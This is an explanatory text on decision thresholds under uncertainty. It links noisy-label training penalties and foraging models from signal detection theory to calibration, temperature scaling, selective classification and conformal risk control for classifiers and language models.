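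Pellegrino and colleagues tested a penalty that is zero whenever the classifier gives an example's label a probability at or below a cut-off, so those examples don't influence training. This resembles the threshold rule, but the cut-offs that worked best in their main experiments were between 0.5% and 10%, far below the rule's 65%. An example whose label gets a probability of 50% still counts in full. The method ignores a label when the classifier has nearly ruled it out, whereas a forager abstains when its evidence is too evenly balanced. A closer match would be a forager that ignored the label "food" when its other evidence made that label very unlikely.

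A second penalty in the same study goes further by multiplying cross-entropy by p raised to a chosen power, so that a very improbable label pushes the classifier away from that label. With a power of 0.5, this happens whenever p is below about 13.5%. None of the three foraging rules does anything comparable.

To test whether these penalties help, the researchers changed between 10% and 40% of the labels in several image collections, trained classifiers on the altered data and used them to find the wrong labels. They scored the search by F1, which is 1 if the search flags every wrong label and no right one. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, ignoring improbable labels raised the score from 0.77 to 0.91 when 40% of the labels were wrong, and from 0.74 to 0.79 when 10% were. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, it made almost no difference at 10%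 (0.818 compared with 0.824 for ordinary training). As with the foragers, doubting the labels helped less when fewer of them were wrong.

The best cut-off also changed with the noise level. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 4% when 10% of the labels were wrong to 10% when 40% were, and the researchers found no setting that was best everywhere. Szczecina kept the foragers' threshold at 65% for every noise level, so the training experiments are, if anything, a reason to distrust that part of the foraging study. The training experiments probably make the new penalties look somewhat better than they are, because the published scores use the best cut-off for each case, while the rival methods designed for noisy labels kept their recommended settings.

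More noise doesn't always make doubt more valuable, either. The researchers repeated the test on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, with a different way of finding errors and a cut-off of 2.5%. Ignoring improbable labels helped a great deal when 10% of the labels were wrong (0.88 compared with 0.75) but did harm when 40% were wrong (0.89 compared with 0.92).

The foragers get their probabilities from a ready-made model of their senses, but a classifier in training has to judge the labels using what it has learned from those same labels. At the start it has learned nothing, and Pellegrino and colleagues warn that applying the cut-off immediately would probably throw away many correct labels. They therefore trained with ordinary cross-entropy for one pass through the data before introducing the cut-off.

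The comparison works best for checking. People often look for suspicious labels so that an expert can examine the photograph and correct the record. The researchers note that it is then usually worth flagging a few correct labels to catch more of the wrong ones. A forager makes much the same trade-off when it takes a second look at a harmless bush.

It is weakest on the cost of a mistake. A forager may die from one false approach, but a wrong label is one of thousands, and the errors can average out. Suppose there are two classes, and the penalties for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant C. This is true of absolute error, for which the penalties are 1 − p and p, and the total is 1. Write ℓ for the penalty under the correct label and η for the chance that the recorded label is wrong. The average penalty in training is then

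(1 − η) × ℓ + η × (C − ℓ) = η × C + (1 − 2η) × ℓ

As long as η is below 50%, lowering the average ℓ also lowers this total. The best classifier on the noisy data is therefore also the best on clean data, even though training treated every label as correct. *The Fisher-Rao Loss for Learning under Label Noise* (2022) gives the general limit for K classes as (K − 1) ÷ K, which is 90% for ten classes, if every wrong label is equally likely.

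Cross-entropy doesn't have this property, because −log p and −log(1 − p) don't add up to a constant. In *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, Ghosh and Manwani (2014) show that none of the standard convex penalties, which are popular because they are efficient to minimise, meets their condition for tolerating noise, though some penalties that are harder to minimise do. Pellegrino and colleagues point out that absolute error, despite this guarantee, has performed poorly on complicated data sets.

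Averaging also works only if the correct label is the most common one for each kind of example. If annotators label 60% of wolves as dogs, adding more photographs labeled the same way won't correct the error. The foragers had this problem at an asymmetric noise level of 0.4, when 60% of predators were labeled as food.

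## Does the best threshold change when the agent must survive many decisions?

An agent with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each decision has a 37% chance of surviving 100 decisions, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times is about 0.37. Reducing the chance of a fatal mistake to 0.1% raises the chance of survival to 90%. Over 1,000 decisions, the safer agent's chance of survival falls to 37%. To have a 90% chance of surviving that long, it would need a risk of about one in 9,500 per decision.

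These figures assume that every agent faces the same risk in every decision. If half of a group never makes a fatal mistake and the other half makes one in 2% of decisions, the average risk is still 1%, but 57% of the group survives 100 decisions.

An agent with more decisions ahead should not necessarily be more cautious, because caution lowers the risk of each decision but can increase the number of decisions. An animal that never left its burrow would avoid fatal mistakes about predators, but it would starve. Even a less cautious animal that gives up a meal today has to find another meal tomorrow, when the predators are still around.

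### The rule for a single decision

Biologists often study such choices with signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a real signal from noise. Suppose an animal hears a rustle of loudness X, and louder rustles are more typical of predators. If p is the base rate of danger, the animal should flee when

P(X if dangerous) ÷ P(X if safe) > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed danger]

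This is the earlier threshold of L ÷ (L + G) with the base rate written separately. The animal forgoes the gain G with a false alarm and suffers the loss L when it misses a danger.

Suppose the signal has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 when the animal is safe and 2 when it is in danger, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and that a missed danger costs ten times as much as a false alarm. The animal should then flee whenever it is less than 91% confident of being safe. If danger is present 10% of the time, that means fleeing when the signal is above 0.95. If danger is present 20% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.54. So the theory predicts that animals will flee from weaker signals where predators are more common.

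In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) applies the same reasoning to defences whose burden is small compared with the harm they prevent. If running from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. People put up with smoke detectors that react to burnt toast for the same reason. Nesse extends the principle to anxiety, cough and fever, which doctors can often suppress safely because the body produces them more readily than most situations require.

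Nesse adds that 99% of responses will be false alarms, but this is true only of noises exactly at the threshold. If half of the noises that make someone run have a 1% chance of being a lion and the other half have a 21% chance, 89% of the responses are false alarms.

### When fleeing uses up reserves

The one-decision formula treats the two costs as fixed. In *Sequential choices using signal detection theory can reverse classical predictions*, McNamara and Trimmer (2019) show that the classical predictions can reverse when those costs depend on later decisions.

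The animal in the model must build up its energy reserves before it can reproduce. It uses one unit of energy at every time step and finds two units if it forages, so its reserves rise by one when it forages and fall by one when it flees. A predator is present with probability p at each step, regardless of what happened before, and kills the animal if it forages. The model leaves out starvation because the animal has enough reserves. The animal also behaves as if it knew all the probabilities, so it never has to risk its life to learn them.

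Let θ (theta) be the chance that the animal ever raises its reserves by one unit. Three things can happen at the next step:

- With probability b, it forages and survives. It has gained its unit.
- With probability a, it flees. It is now one unit lower, so it has to gain two units to reach the same goal. Its chance of gaining each one is θ, and its chance of gaining both is θ².
- Otherwise it dies.

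Adding up the ways to succeed gives

θ = b + a × θ²

This is a quadratic equation. One of its solutions is greater than 1 and can't be a probability, and the other is

θ = [1 − √(1 − 4ab)] ÷ 2a

The animal's chance of gaining k units is θ^k, so in this model the threshold that maximises θ is best however many units the animal must gain.

The animal flees when the signal of danger exceeds its threshold, so a higher threshold means a bolder animal, whereas raising the confidence thresholds discussed earlier meant more caution. The table uses the same two signal distributions as before and a 10% probability of danger.

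| Flees when the signal exceeds | Chance of fleeing (a) | Chance of foraging safely (b) | Chance of dying at each step | θ | Chance of gaining ten units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 45% | 0.2% | 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 62% | 0.7% | 0.975 | 78% |
| 1 | 23% | 76% | 1.6% | 0.971 | 75% |
| 2 | 7% | 88% | 5.0% | 0.942 | 55% |

The most cautious animal has by far the lowest risk at each step but the worst chance of reaching its goal. It flees more often than it forages, so its reserves tend to fall, and it usually makes a fatal mistake before it can rebuild them.

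The animals with thresholds of 0.5 and 1 do almost equally well. The first gains about a quarter of a unit per step on average, so it needs about four steps to gain a unit, with a 0.7% risk of death at each step. The second needs about two steps, with a 1.6% risk at each. Both therefore face roughly a 3% chance of death for each unit they gain. The best threshold is about 0.61.

### Why more danger can call for more boldness

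If the probability of danger doubles to 20%, the best threshold rises from 0.61 to 0.76, so the animal should ignore some signals that used to make it flee.

An animal that forages when it is safe gains its unit, but if it flees it still has a θ² chance of gaining that unit later. It should therefore forage when its confidence in being safe exceeds θ². This threshold falls from about 95% at the lower level of danger to about 87% at the higher level, because extra danger reduces the value of the future that fleeing preserves.

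The higher base rate alone would lower the threshold, because it makes any given signal more likely to mean danger. The threshold rises only because the fall in the required confidence has a larger effect. In the one-decision formula, the odds of safety fall from 9 to 4, a factor of 2.25, while the cost of a false alarm relative to a missed danger triples, from about 0.05 to 0.15.

If danger rises permanently from 10% to 20%, the best threshold rises from 0.61 to 0.76. Someone who kept using the costs measured at 10% danger would instead calculate a new threshold of about 0.20. At 20% danger, an animal with that threshold has a 13% chance of gaining ten units, compared with 49% at the best threshold and 47% at the old one. Avoiding a much more timid threshold therefore matters more here than becoming bolder.

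However, a threshold of 0.20 would be exactly right if danger doubled for one step and then returned to 10% for good. The animal's future prospects would be as good as before, so it would make sense to wait.

### Hunger, disease and danger that passes

An earlier paper, *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017), lets the threshold depend on the animal's reserves. The animal gains and loses energy in the same way, but starves if its reserves reach zero and reproduces if they reach ten units. With one unit left, it should forage however strong the signal of danger is, because it will starve if it flees. As its reserves grow, it can be more cautious. When danger is present 10% of the time, an animal with five units has an 85.6% chance of eventually reproducing if it drops to four and a 90.4% chance if it rises to six. It should therefore forage if it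 is more than 85.6 ÷ 90.4, or about 95%, confident of being safe. Szczecina's simulated foragers used a 65% threshold however hungry they were.

At every reserve level where the animal has a real choice, more danger again makes an optimally behaving animal more willing to forage. More food makes it less willing, because a missed meal is easier to replace. Trimmer and colleagues found the same reversal for animals that only need to survive for a fixed period, such as a small bird in winter, and for animals that maximise their expected survival time.

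The reversal weakens when the animal can also die of something it can't control, such as disease. If predators are very rare, the animal should be bold, because even a fairly strong signal is probably a false alarm and fleeing prolongs the time in which it could die of disease. If predators are somewhat more common, it should be more cautious, because the same signal is more often real and the animal can still recover what it loses by fleeing. If they are very common, it can't keep fleeing and has to be bold again. The best threshold for fleeing therefore falls and then rises as predators become more common.

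Trimmer and colleagues plot this U-shape for background death rates of 50% to 99% per step, which few animals could survive for long, but they report that it occurs at every rate above zero. Solving McNamara and Trimmer's equation also produces the U-shape at much lower rates. The last column of the table replaces a × θ² with a × θ, which applies to an animal whose reserves stay the same when it flees.

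| Probability of danger | Best threshold if fleeing costs one unit and only predators kill | The same, with a 5% chance of other death at each step | Best threshold if fleeing costs nothing, with a 5% chance of other death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.54 | 1.61 | 1.18 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 1.39 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 1.26 | 1.41 | 0.29 |

The first column rises throughout and the last falls, as the classical theory predicts. In the middle column, doubling the danger from 10% to 20% makes the best threshold slightly more cautious. With a 1% chance of other death at each step, the same doubling barely moves the threshold, which stays between 0.93 and 0.94. When danger is at 10% and nothing else kills the animal, its risk from predators at the best threshold is 0.8%, only slightly less than that 1%. So even at moderate levels of danger, a clear reversal occurs only when predation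 is the main cause of death.

The classical prediction also holds when danger soon passes. Trimmer and colleagues model a world that switches between two levels of danger. When each level tends to last, the animal should be bolder at the higher one. When the level switches often, the animal should flee readily while danger is high, because it can soon feed more safely.

Someone setting a threshold for an agent therefore has to know whether the agent will have to do postponed work later under the same risk. A delivery robot can avoid danger by waiting for a crowd to pass, but if the streets are always crowded and it has to make the same number of deliveries, every delivery it postpones will be just as risky tomorrow.

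### Was the reversal new?

In *Coping with danger and deception*, a review in *The American Naturalist*, Holen and Sherratt (2021) reply that biologists already had models of repeated encounters in which more danger could make an animal either more or less accepting. These models covered prey choice, mate search, help for relatives, and predators that lure victims by mimicry. Holen and Sherratt class them as versions of a second standard model, alongside the one in which each encounter is analyzed separately.

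They find that an animal should accept more of what it encounters as bad encounters become more common only if those encounters are bad relative to the alternatives, not bad in themselves. For example, suppose a bird finds one insect a minute and takes another minute to eat it. A plump insect provides 10 units of energy and a thin one 3. If half are plump, the bird does best to skip the thin ones, which gives it 3.3 units a minute compared with 3.25 if it eats everything. If only one in five is plump, it should eat the thin ones too, because eating everything gives it 2.2 units a minute and skipping them gives it 1.7. If the thin insects were poisonous, it should never knowingly eat one, however common they became.

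This makes the reversal less surprising than the 2017 paper suggests. McNamara and Trimmer credit Reeve and Getty with noticing earlier that a change in the base rate can work in either direction, and present their own result as a special case of Getty's. They add a simple case in which the animal's reserves cause the reversal. *Time-variant payoffs and signal detection theory*, a 2024 conference paper by Biegler and Brandtzæg, reports that the reversal can also happen within a single encounter if the payoffs change during it.

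### What real animals do

The evidence from real animals is mixed. Trimmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which cichlid fish that had lived with high background risk responded less strongly to chemical alarm cues than those that had lived with low risk. This fits the risk allocation hypothesis, which predicts less vigilance in places that are always dangerous. But *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish* (Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues, 2024) reports that background risk made fish more fearful.

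Researchers can use results like these to test the model only if they also know how much the animal loses by hiding and how long it expects the danger to last. Fish that lose little by hiding should become more cautious under both theories.

It also matters whether an experiment varies the current threat or the background risk. *Risk allocation in a freshwater gastropod*, a study of snails, notes that many kinds of animals defend themselves more when predators pose a greater risk. An animal can do this and still be bolder overall where danger is always present, just as the animal in the model flees from strong signals and ignores weak ones at every level of danger.

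It is similarly difficult to infer what an animal believes from how it reacts. Trimmer and colleagues point out that if one group of caged animals is less easily startled than another, it may consider its surroundings more dangerous, because animals that feel constantly threatened may have stopped reacting to doubtful signals. The classical theory suggests instead that the more easily startled group perceives more danger.

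Many animals also rely on the alarm calls of other species. Such a call is like a label from somebody else's classifier, because the caller has already applied its own threshold. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (Turner, Spike and Magrath, 2023) shows that these calls are most useful when caller and listener have similar amounts to lose. A more vulnerable caller gives too many false alarms for the listener, and a less vulnerable one misses too many of the listener's predators. Hornbills, for example, respond to monkeys' alarm calls about crowned eagles, which hunt both, but not to their calls about leopards, which seldom threaten hornbills. When Turner and colleagues also account for the reserves that fleeing uses up, moderate danger favours listeners that flee when they hear such calls, but very high and lasting danger favours those that ignore them.

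### Thresholds that evolved

In all these models, the researcher decides what the animal should maximise. In *How should prey animals respond to uncertain threats?*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2011) instead let simulated prey evolve without giving them a goal.

At every step, each animal sees one object and receives a score that tends to be higher for threats. It flees if the score exceeds its threshold. If it stays and the object is a threat, it may die. If it flees, it is less likely to mate during that step. Its offspring inherit its threshold with a small random change, and the simulation removes animals at random to keep the population at about 2,000.

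In the main example, 15% of the objects were threats, staying near one was fatal 80% of the time, and fleeing halved the chance of mating. The scores averaged 0 for threats and −2 for harmless objects. The formula predicted a threshold of −1.645, and the population settled at an average of −1.605. At that threshold, an animal flees from about 35% of harmless objects and fails to flee from about 5% of threats. Fifty further runs with randomly chosen settings also agreed well with the formula.

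The agreement shows that natural selection favours the threshold that makes a lineage grow fastest, not the one that makes its members live longest, in a world that meets the formula's assumptions. An animal in this world would live longest by fleeing from everything, but it would leave fewer offspring. The simulated animals live exactly the kind of life that the formula assumes, so the agreement doesn't show that real prey behave as the formula predicts.

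More predators make these prey more timid. By the researchers' formula, doubling the share of real threats to 30% would lower the threshold from −1.645 to −2.09. By McNamara and Trimmer's analysis, the threshold moves in this classical direction because fleeing reduces the prey's chance of mating now but doesn't use up reserves that they would have to rebuild under the same danger.

### More danger or noisier senses

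Most of these results concern what happens when predators become more common. Szczecina's foraging study instead kept the number of predators the same and made the animals' senses worse, so the reversal may not apply to it.

Turner and colleagues give a version of the one-decision formula that separates the two. For bell-shaped signals of equal spread, with an average of 0 when the animal is safe and d when it is in danger, the best threshold is

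d ÷ 2 + (1 ÷ d) × ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] + (1 ÷ d) × ln[cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed danger]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. More danger raises p, which affects only the middle term. Noisier senses lower d, which moves the midpoint between the two averages and gives more weight to both the base rate and the costs. An animal with sharp senses can set its threshold near the midpoint and make few errors of either kind, but one with poor senses has to choose which kind to make more often.

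Zylberberg and DeWeese emphasise this effect of noise. In their main example, the costs imply that an animal should flee whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 4.6%. That figure doesn't depend on how well the animal can see, but its behaviour does:

| Distance between the average scores | Harmless objects it flees from | Real threats it fails to flee from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 36% | 5% |
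| 1 | 79% | 4% |

With fixed costs, then, noise makes a well-adapted animal flee much more often even though the confidence it requires stays the same.

The required confidence does change for an animal that has to win back its reserves. For McNamara and Trimmer's animal at 10% danger, with no other causes of death, halving the distance between its two average signals from 2 to 1 lowers its chance of ever gaining a unit from about 0.98 to 0.92. The confidence it needs before it forages therefore falls from 95% to 85%, and it would forage in the presence of about half of the predators it met, up from 8%. It accepts this high risk because, if it fled, it would have to make up the loss later with the same poor senses.

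## What if the confidence figures are wrong?

Suppose abstaining carries a loss of 1 and an error carries a loss of 5. Under Chow's rule, the agent then acts only when its confidence is above 80%. At 90% confidence it acts, with an expected loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. But if only 70% of its answers at that confidence are right, its average loss is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is more than the loss from abstaining.

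Figures that are too low also do harm. An agent that is 75% confident in answers that are right 90% of the time abstains at a cost of 1, when acting would have cost 0.5 on average. But a wrong figure matters only if it puts the case on the wrong side of the threshold. An agent that is 99% confident in answers that are right 85% of the time is still right to act at these costs. It would be wrong to act if an error cost 20, because the threshold would then be 95%.

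### Too bold and too cautious

Ferrer measured the harm from wrong probabilities in a simulation of 100,000 cases, 90% of which belong to one class. One set of probabilities was exactly right. Ferrer distorted the other by halving the weight of the evidence (on a logarithmic scale) and adding a bias towards the common class. In the table, an error counts as a loss of 1.

| Cost of abstaining | Abstentions, distorted | Abstentions, correct | Average cost, distorted | Average cost, correct |
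|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 61.5% | 41.1% | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 12.3% | 14.1% | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 6.7% | 8.2% | 0.052 | 0.035 |
| 0.4 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 0.076 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.079 | 0.047 |

In the third row, which has the same 1-to-5 ratio as the example above, the distortion raises the average cost by about half. Subtracting the cost of the abstentions leaves errors on about 3.9% of all cases with the distorted probabilities and 1.9% with the correct ones. A system with correct probabilities and no option to abstain would do better than the distorted one, at an average cost of only 0.047.

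The same distortion makes the system too cautious when the penalty for abstaining is very low and too bold when the penalty is higher. Ferrer's settings imply that a stated 99% for the common class is really about 99.7%, so the system abstains on many cases that it should accept. A stated 80% is really about 40%, so it assigns some cases to the common class when the rare one is more likely. Simply making such a system more cautious would increase the unnecessary abstentions.

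### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest common correction. It divides the logarithm of each class probability by a single temperature, T, and applies softmax again. With two classes, this raises the odds to the power 1/T. At T = 2, a confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1), and 99% becomes 91%. Confidence moves towards an even split when T is above 1 and away from it when T is below 1.

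To find the temperature, a designer keeps some labelled cases out of training, because the classifier's scores on its training cases are likely to be biased. For each temperature tried, the designer recalculates the probabilities for these cases and averages the cross-entropy penalty, which is −log of the probability given to the true class. The designer then uses the temperature with the lowest average penalty for every later case.

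Suppose a two-class classifier gives 90% confidence on every held-out case but is right on only 70% of them. Its average log loss is 0.76 without a correction. Temperature scaling reduces this to a minimum of 0.61 at a temperature of about 2.6, which lowers the 90% confidence to 70%. An agent that acts only above 80% confidence will then correctly abstain on these cases. The same temperature lowers 99% to 85%, so the agent would still act on a case where the classifier's original confidence was 99%.

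However, a single temperature can correct only one kind of distortion. If the classifier's 99% answers were right only 75% of the time, they would need a temperature of about 4.2, and no single temperature would correct both confidence levels.

Temperature scaling also can't correct a mistaken base rate. At a noise level of 0.3, Szczecina's foragers would have 70% confidence in both labels if the label were their only evidence, although "food" is right 95% of the time and "predator" 24% of the time. No temperature can raise confidence in "food" while lowering it in "predator". Multiplying the odds of food by 7.5, the true ratio of food to predators, corrects both.

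Ferrer's tests on simulated data with ten classes show the same limits. The costs below are for systems that can abstain, and are scaled so that a system that always makes the same decision scores 1.

| Problem with the probabilities | No correction | Temperature only | Temperature plus a constant for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them too close together | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Wrong base rates | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.14 |

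The correct probabilities also score 0.14, so both corrections in the first row fully undo the distortion. Adding a constant for each class works in the second row because it can correct the base rates. Ferrer chose distortions that the fuller correction could undo exactly, but reports that this correction usually does an excellent job on real systems too.

### What a good order is worth

With two classes, temperature scaling never changes which of two cases has the higher confidence. If a classifier is surer of its wrong answers than of its right ones, it will still be so afterwards. (With more classes, the most probable class stays the same for each case, but the order of the cases can change. One case might have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another 61% and three times 13%. At T = 2 their confidences become 55% and 42%.)

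If the only goal is fewer errors per answer, an agent doesn't need to correct its confidence figures. It can sort its cases by confidence and abstain on the bottom fifth, then the bottom two fifths, and so on. If lower-confidence cases are wrong more often, the error rate on the remaining cases falls at each step, whether the highest confidence is 99% or 60%.

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, rely on the order of confidence figures in this way to check scientific claims. A language model splits each claim into conditions, and a second model scores how strongly sentences from the literature support or contradict each condition. The confidence figure is the largest gap between support and contradiction among the conditions essential to the claim. The researchers didn't calibrate this figure, but they report that abstaining when it was low substantially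 reduced the error rate at moderate coverage, across six language models.

A gap of 0.8 on that scale doesn't mean that the answer has an 80% chance of being right, so we can't use Chow's rule to turn the costs of error into a threshold for it. The gaps may also rank answers in the wrong order. If the evidence strongly supports one essential condition but doesn't address two others, the system concludes with high confidence that there isn't enough information, because only the largest gap counts.

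The usual ranking measures don't reveal this kind of problem with the threshold. Ferrer notes that the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well scores separate two classes, stays the same under any correction that preserves the order of the scores. It therefore reflects what the scores could achieve with a well-chosen threshold. In one of Ferrer's two-class examples, the threshold calculated from the costs gave a cost of 0.60 on the same relative scale, while the best threshold for the same distorted scores gave 0.37.

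### Counting errors instead of trusting figures

A designer can find a good threshold by counting errors on held-out cases. The invented record below covers 1,000 such cases, again with a penalty of 1 for abstaining and 5 for an error.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Errors | Cost of acting on all of them | Cost of abstaining on all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 400 | 8 | 40 | 400 |
| 95% | 200 | 20 | 100 | 200 |
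| 90% | 200 | 60 | 300 | 200 |
| 70% | 200 | 90 | 450 | 200 |

An agent that treats the figures as accurate and uses a threshold of 80% acts on the first three groups, at a total cost of 640. Acting on only the first two reduces the total to 540. The designer can therefore get the lower cost by setting the threshold at 95%, without correcting the figures. Ferrer considers this approach completely valid if the costs stay the same and nobody needs to read the figures as probabilities. If the costs change, the designer has to choose the threshold again.

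Sometimes nobody can put a figure on the harm an error would do. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of deciding when a self-driving system should hand control back to the driver. They instead let the user choose an acceptable error rate, then look for the threshold that gives the most coverage without exceeding that rate.

The difficulty is that a low error count may be due to luck. A classifier that is wrong 3% of the time will still get 100 cases in a row right about one time in twenty. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure therefore compares the target with a cautious upper bound on the error rate:

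1. Sort the held-out cases by confidence and place a trial threshold in the middle.
2. Count the errors among the cases above it.
3. Calculate how high the true error rate could be before so few errors became very unlikely. This is the upper bound.
4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat, halving the range each time. With 25,000 held-out cases this takes 15 rounds.

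The user also chooses how often the method may fail, which the researchers set at one time in 1,000. The search calculates a bound in each of its 15 rounds, and any of them could be wrong by chance, so each may fail only one time in 15,000. The probability that all 15 bounds hold is then at least 99.9%, so the guarantee covers whichever one the search ends on.

They tested the procedure on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, using about 25,000 images to choose the threshold and as many to check the result. The figures are for ResNet-50, the better of their two networks. In the easier version of the task, an answer counts as right if the true class is among the network's five best guesses.

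| Task | Target error rate | Coverage | Error rate on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 2% | 26% | 1.6% |
| One guess | 5% | 49% | 4.7% |
| One guess | 10% | 65% | 9.9% |
| One guess | 20% | 87% | 19.6% |
| Five guesses | 1% | 38% | 0.9% |
| Five guesses | 2% | 59% | 1.9% |
| Five guesses | 5% | 88% | 4.6% |

Lowering the error rate further means classifying fewer images. With one guess per image, cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% means abstaining on another 16% of the images, and cutting it from 5% to 2% means abstaining on another 23%. These networks are old, and better ones would classify more images at the same error rates, but the method works with any classifier.

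It also works with any confidence score, though with a poor one the classifier can accept fewer cases at the same error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the ordinary softmax figure with a method that runs the network repeatedly, switching off random parts each time, and measures how much the output varies. When each method accepted 60% of the ImageNet photographs, the error rate was 10% with the softmax figure and more than 20% with the repeated runs.

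Small samples also reduce coverage. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, the researchers had about 5,000 images for choosing the threshold. For a target error rate of 2%, the procedure accepted about 1,000 of them with 12 errors, an observed rate of 1.2%. It left a margin below 2% because an error rate measured on so few cases could be low by luck.

A cap on the error rate can still lead to bad decisions, because it applies to the average across all accepted cases. In the invented record above, the first three groups together contain 88 errors in 800 cases, or 11%. A designer who tolerates 12% might accept all three, even though 30% of the answers in the third group are wrong and abstaining on them would do less harm. The procedure also treats all errors alike, so a false approach counts no more than a false alarm. Geifman and El-Yaniv leave controlling the two separately to future work.

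### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control needs a smaller allowance for luck because its guarantee is weaker. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes the method for any monotone loss, meaning one that can't increase as the agent becomes more cautious. For an agent that can abstain, a suitable loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. This loss is monotone because raising the threshold can turn a wrong answer into an abstention but never the reverse.

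The method also requires the held-out cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) explains that the prediction model must stay fixed and that the most cautious setting must always meet the target. A setting that makes the agent always abstain satisfies this last condition, whatever the target.

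With these conditions in place, the agent uses the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers on held-out cases + 1) ÷ (held-out cases + 1) ≤ target

Say there are 99 held-out cases and the target is 5%. The agent can allow four wrong answers, because (4 + 1) ÷ 100 is exactly 5%. Suppose the classifier's wrong answers have confidences of 97%, 93%, 88%, 84%, 79% and lower. The threshold has to be just above 79% to exclude the fifth error. If 70 cases lie above it, the agent answers those and abstains on the other 29.

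This works because the new case, when pooled with the 99 old ones, is equally likely to be any of the 100. If the agent knew all 100 true labels, it could choose the lowest threshold that allows at most five wrong answers, and the chance that the new case was among them would be at most 5%. The agent doesn't know the new label, so it counts the new case as an error, which is the "+ 1" at the top of the formula. The resulting threshold is at least as high as the one it would choose if it knew the label, and a higher threshold can't produce more wrong answers.

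The method adds one error to the count even when the agent made none on the held-out cases, so it needs a minimum number of cases. An error target of 5% requires at least 19, 1% requires at least 99, and 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer, the agent has to abstain on everything.

### Errors per case and errors per answer

In the example with 99 cases, the agent answers 70 and gets four wrong. That is 4.0% of all cases but 5.7% of those it answers. Someone who receives an answer cares about the second figure, the selective risk, but the method controls only the first.

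Selective risk, the share of the agent's answers that are wrong, isn't monotone, because it can rise when the agent raises its confidence threshold. Imagine ten cases in which the only wrong answer has a confidence of 97%. If the agent answers all ten, 10% of its answers are wrong. If it raises its threshold until only two answers remain, including the wrong one, 50% are wrong. The error rate across all ten cases is 10% both times. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that its method can miss its target by an arbitrarily large amount when the loss isn't monotone.

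Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, kept the loss monotone by counting wrong answers as a share of all questions. They had Gemini Pro, Google's language model, answer each question once and then ten more times with some randomness. The confidence score was the number of extra answers that agreed with the first, as judged by the same model, and conformal risk control set the score required to answer rather than abstain. They report that this kept wrong answers within the chosen limit. On a data set with long answers, the method also abstained less than methods based on the probabilities of the answer's words.

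With this loss, a system can meet a low error target even if its answers are often wrong. A system that answers only one question in ten and gets half of those answers wrong has an error rate of 5%. The designer should therefore also report coverage, so that users can work out how often an answer is wrong.

The promised error rate also depends on how accurately the answers are marked. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues marked most answers automatically and checked samples of 100 by hand. On the data set with long answers, a standard measure of word overlap marked 45 out of 100 incorrectly. They used the language model as the marker instead and chose a setting that made four mistakes, but they acknowledge that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one. A measured rate of 5% could therefore mean a true rate of up to 10%.

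Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure controls errors per answer. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues object that its search may fail to find a threshold that meets the target, because the error rate can rise and fall as the threshold moves. Geifman and El-Yaniv acknowledge that the bound on the error rate can be far from the target if the confidence scores rank the cases badly. But the bound still holds, so a user who checks it instead of assuming the search succeeded won't be misled.

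The original paper on conformal risk control handles losses that aren't monotone by replacing the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but makes the agent very cautious unless the loss was already nearly monotone. Researchers have since found other ways to extend the method to such losses.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that when the agent chooses from a fixed list of m thresholds using n held-out cases, the risk can exceed the target by an amount on the order of √(log m ÷ n). With 100 thresholds, this expression is about 0.07 for 1,000 cases and 0.02 for 10,000, though the exact excess also depends on constants that the expression leaves out. Adding thresholds does much less harm than having fewer cases, since going from 100 thresholds to 10,000 multiplies the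 expression by only 1.4.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two parts. The first shows that a monotone loss makes the choice of threshold stable, meaning roughly that one more case can't push the threshold in the dangerous direction. The second shows that this stability keeps the risk under control. A method that is stable for another reason can therefore have a similar guarantee.

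### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal risk control guarantees a limit on the average error across all the cases that might turn up. Suppose nine scans in ten are clear and the agent never misreads them, but it gives a wrong answer on half of the blurred ones. Its overall error rate meets a 5% limit, yet a patient with a blurred scan has a 50% chance of a wrong answer. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, note that a finite sample can't support such a guarantee for every individual input without assumptions about how the data arise. A designer can get a guarantee for groups chosen in advance, such as blurred scans, but each group needs enough held-out cases of its own.

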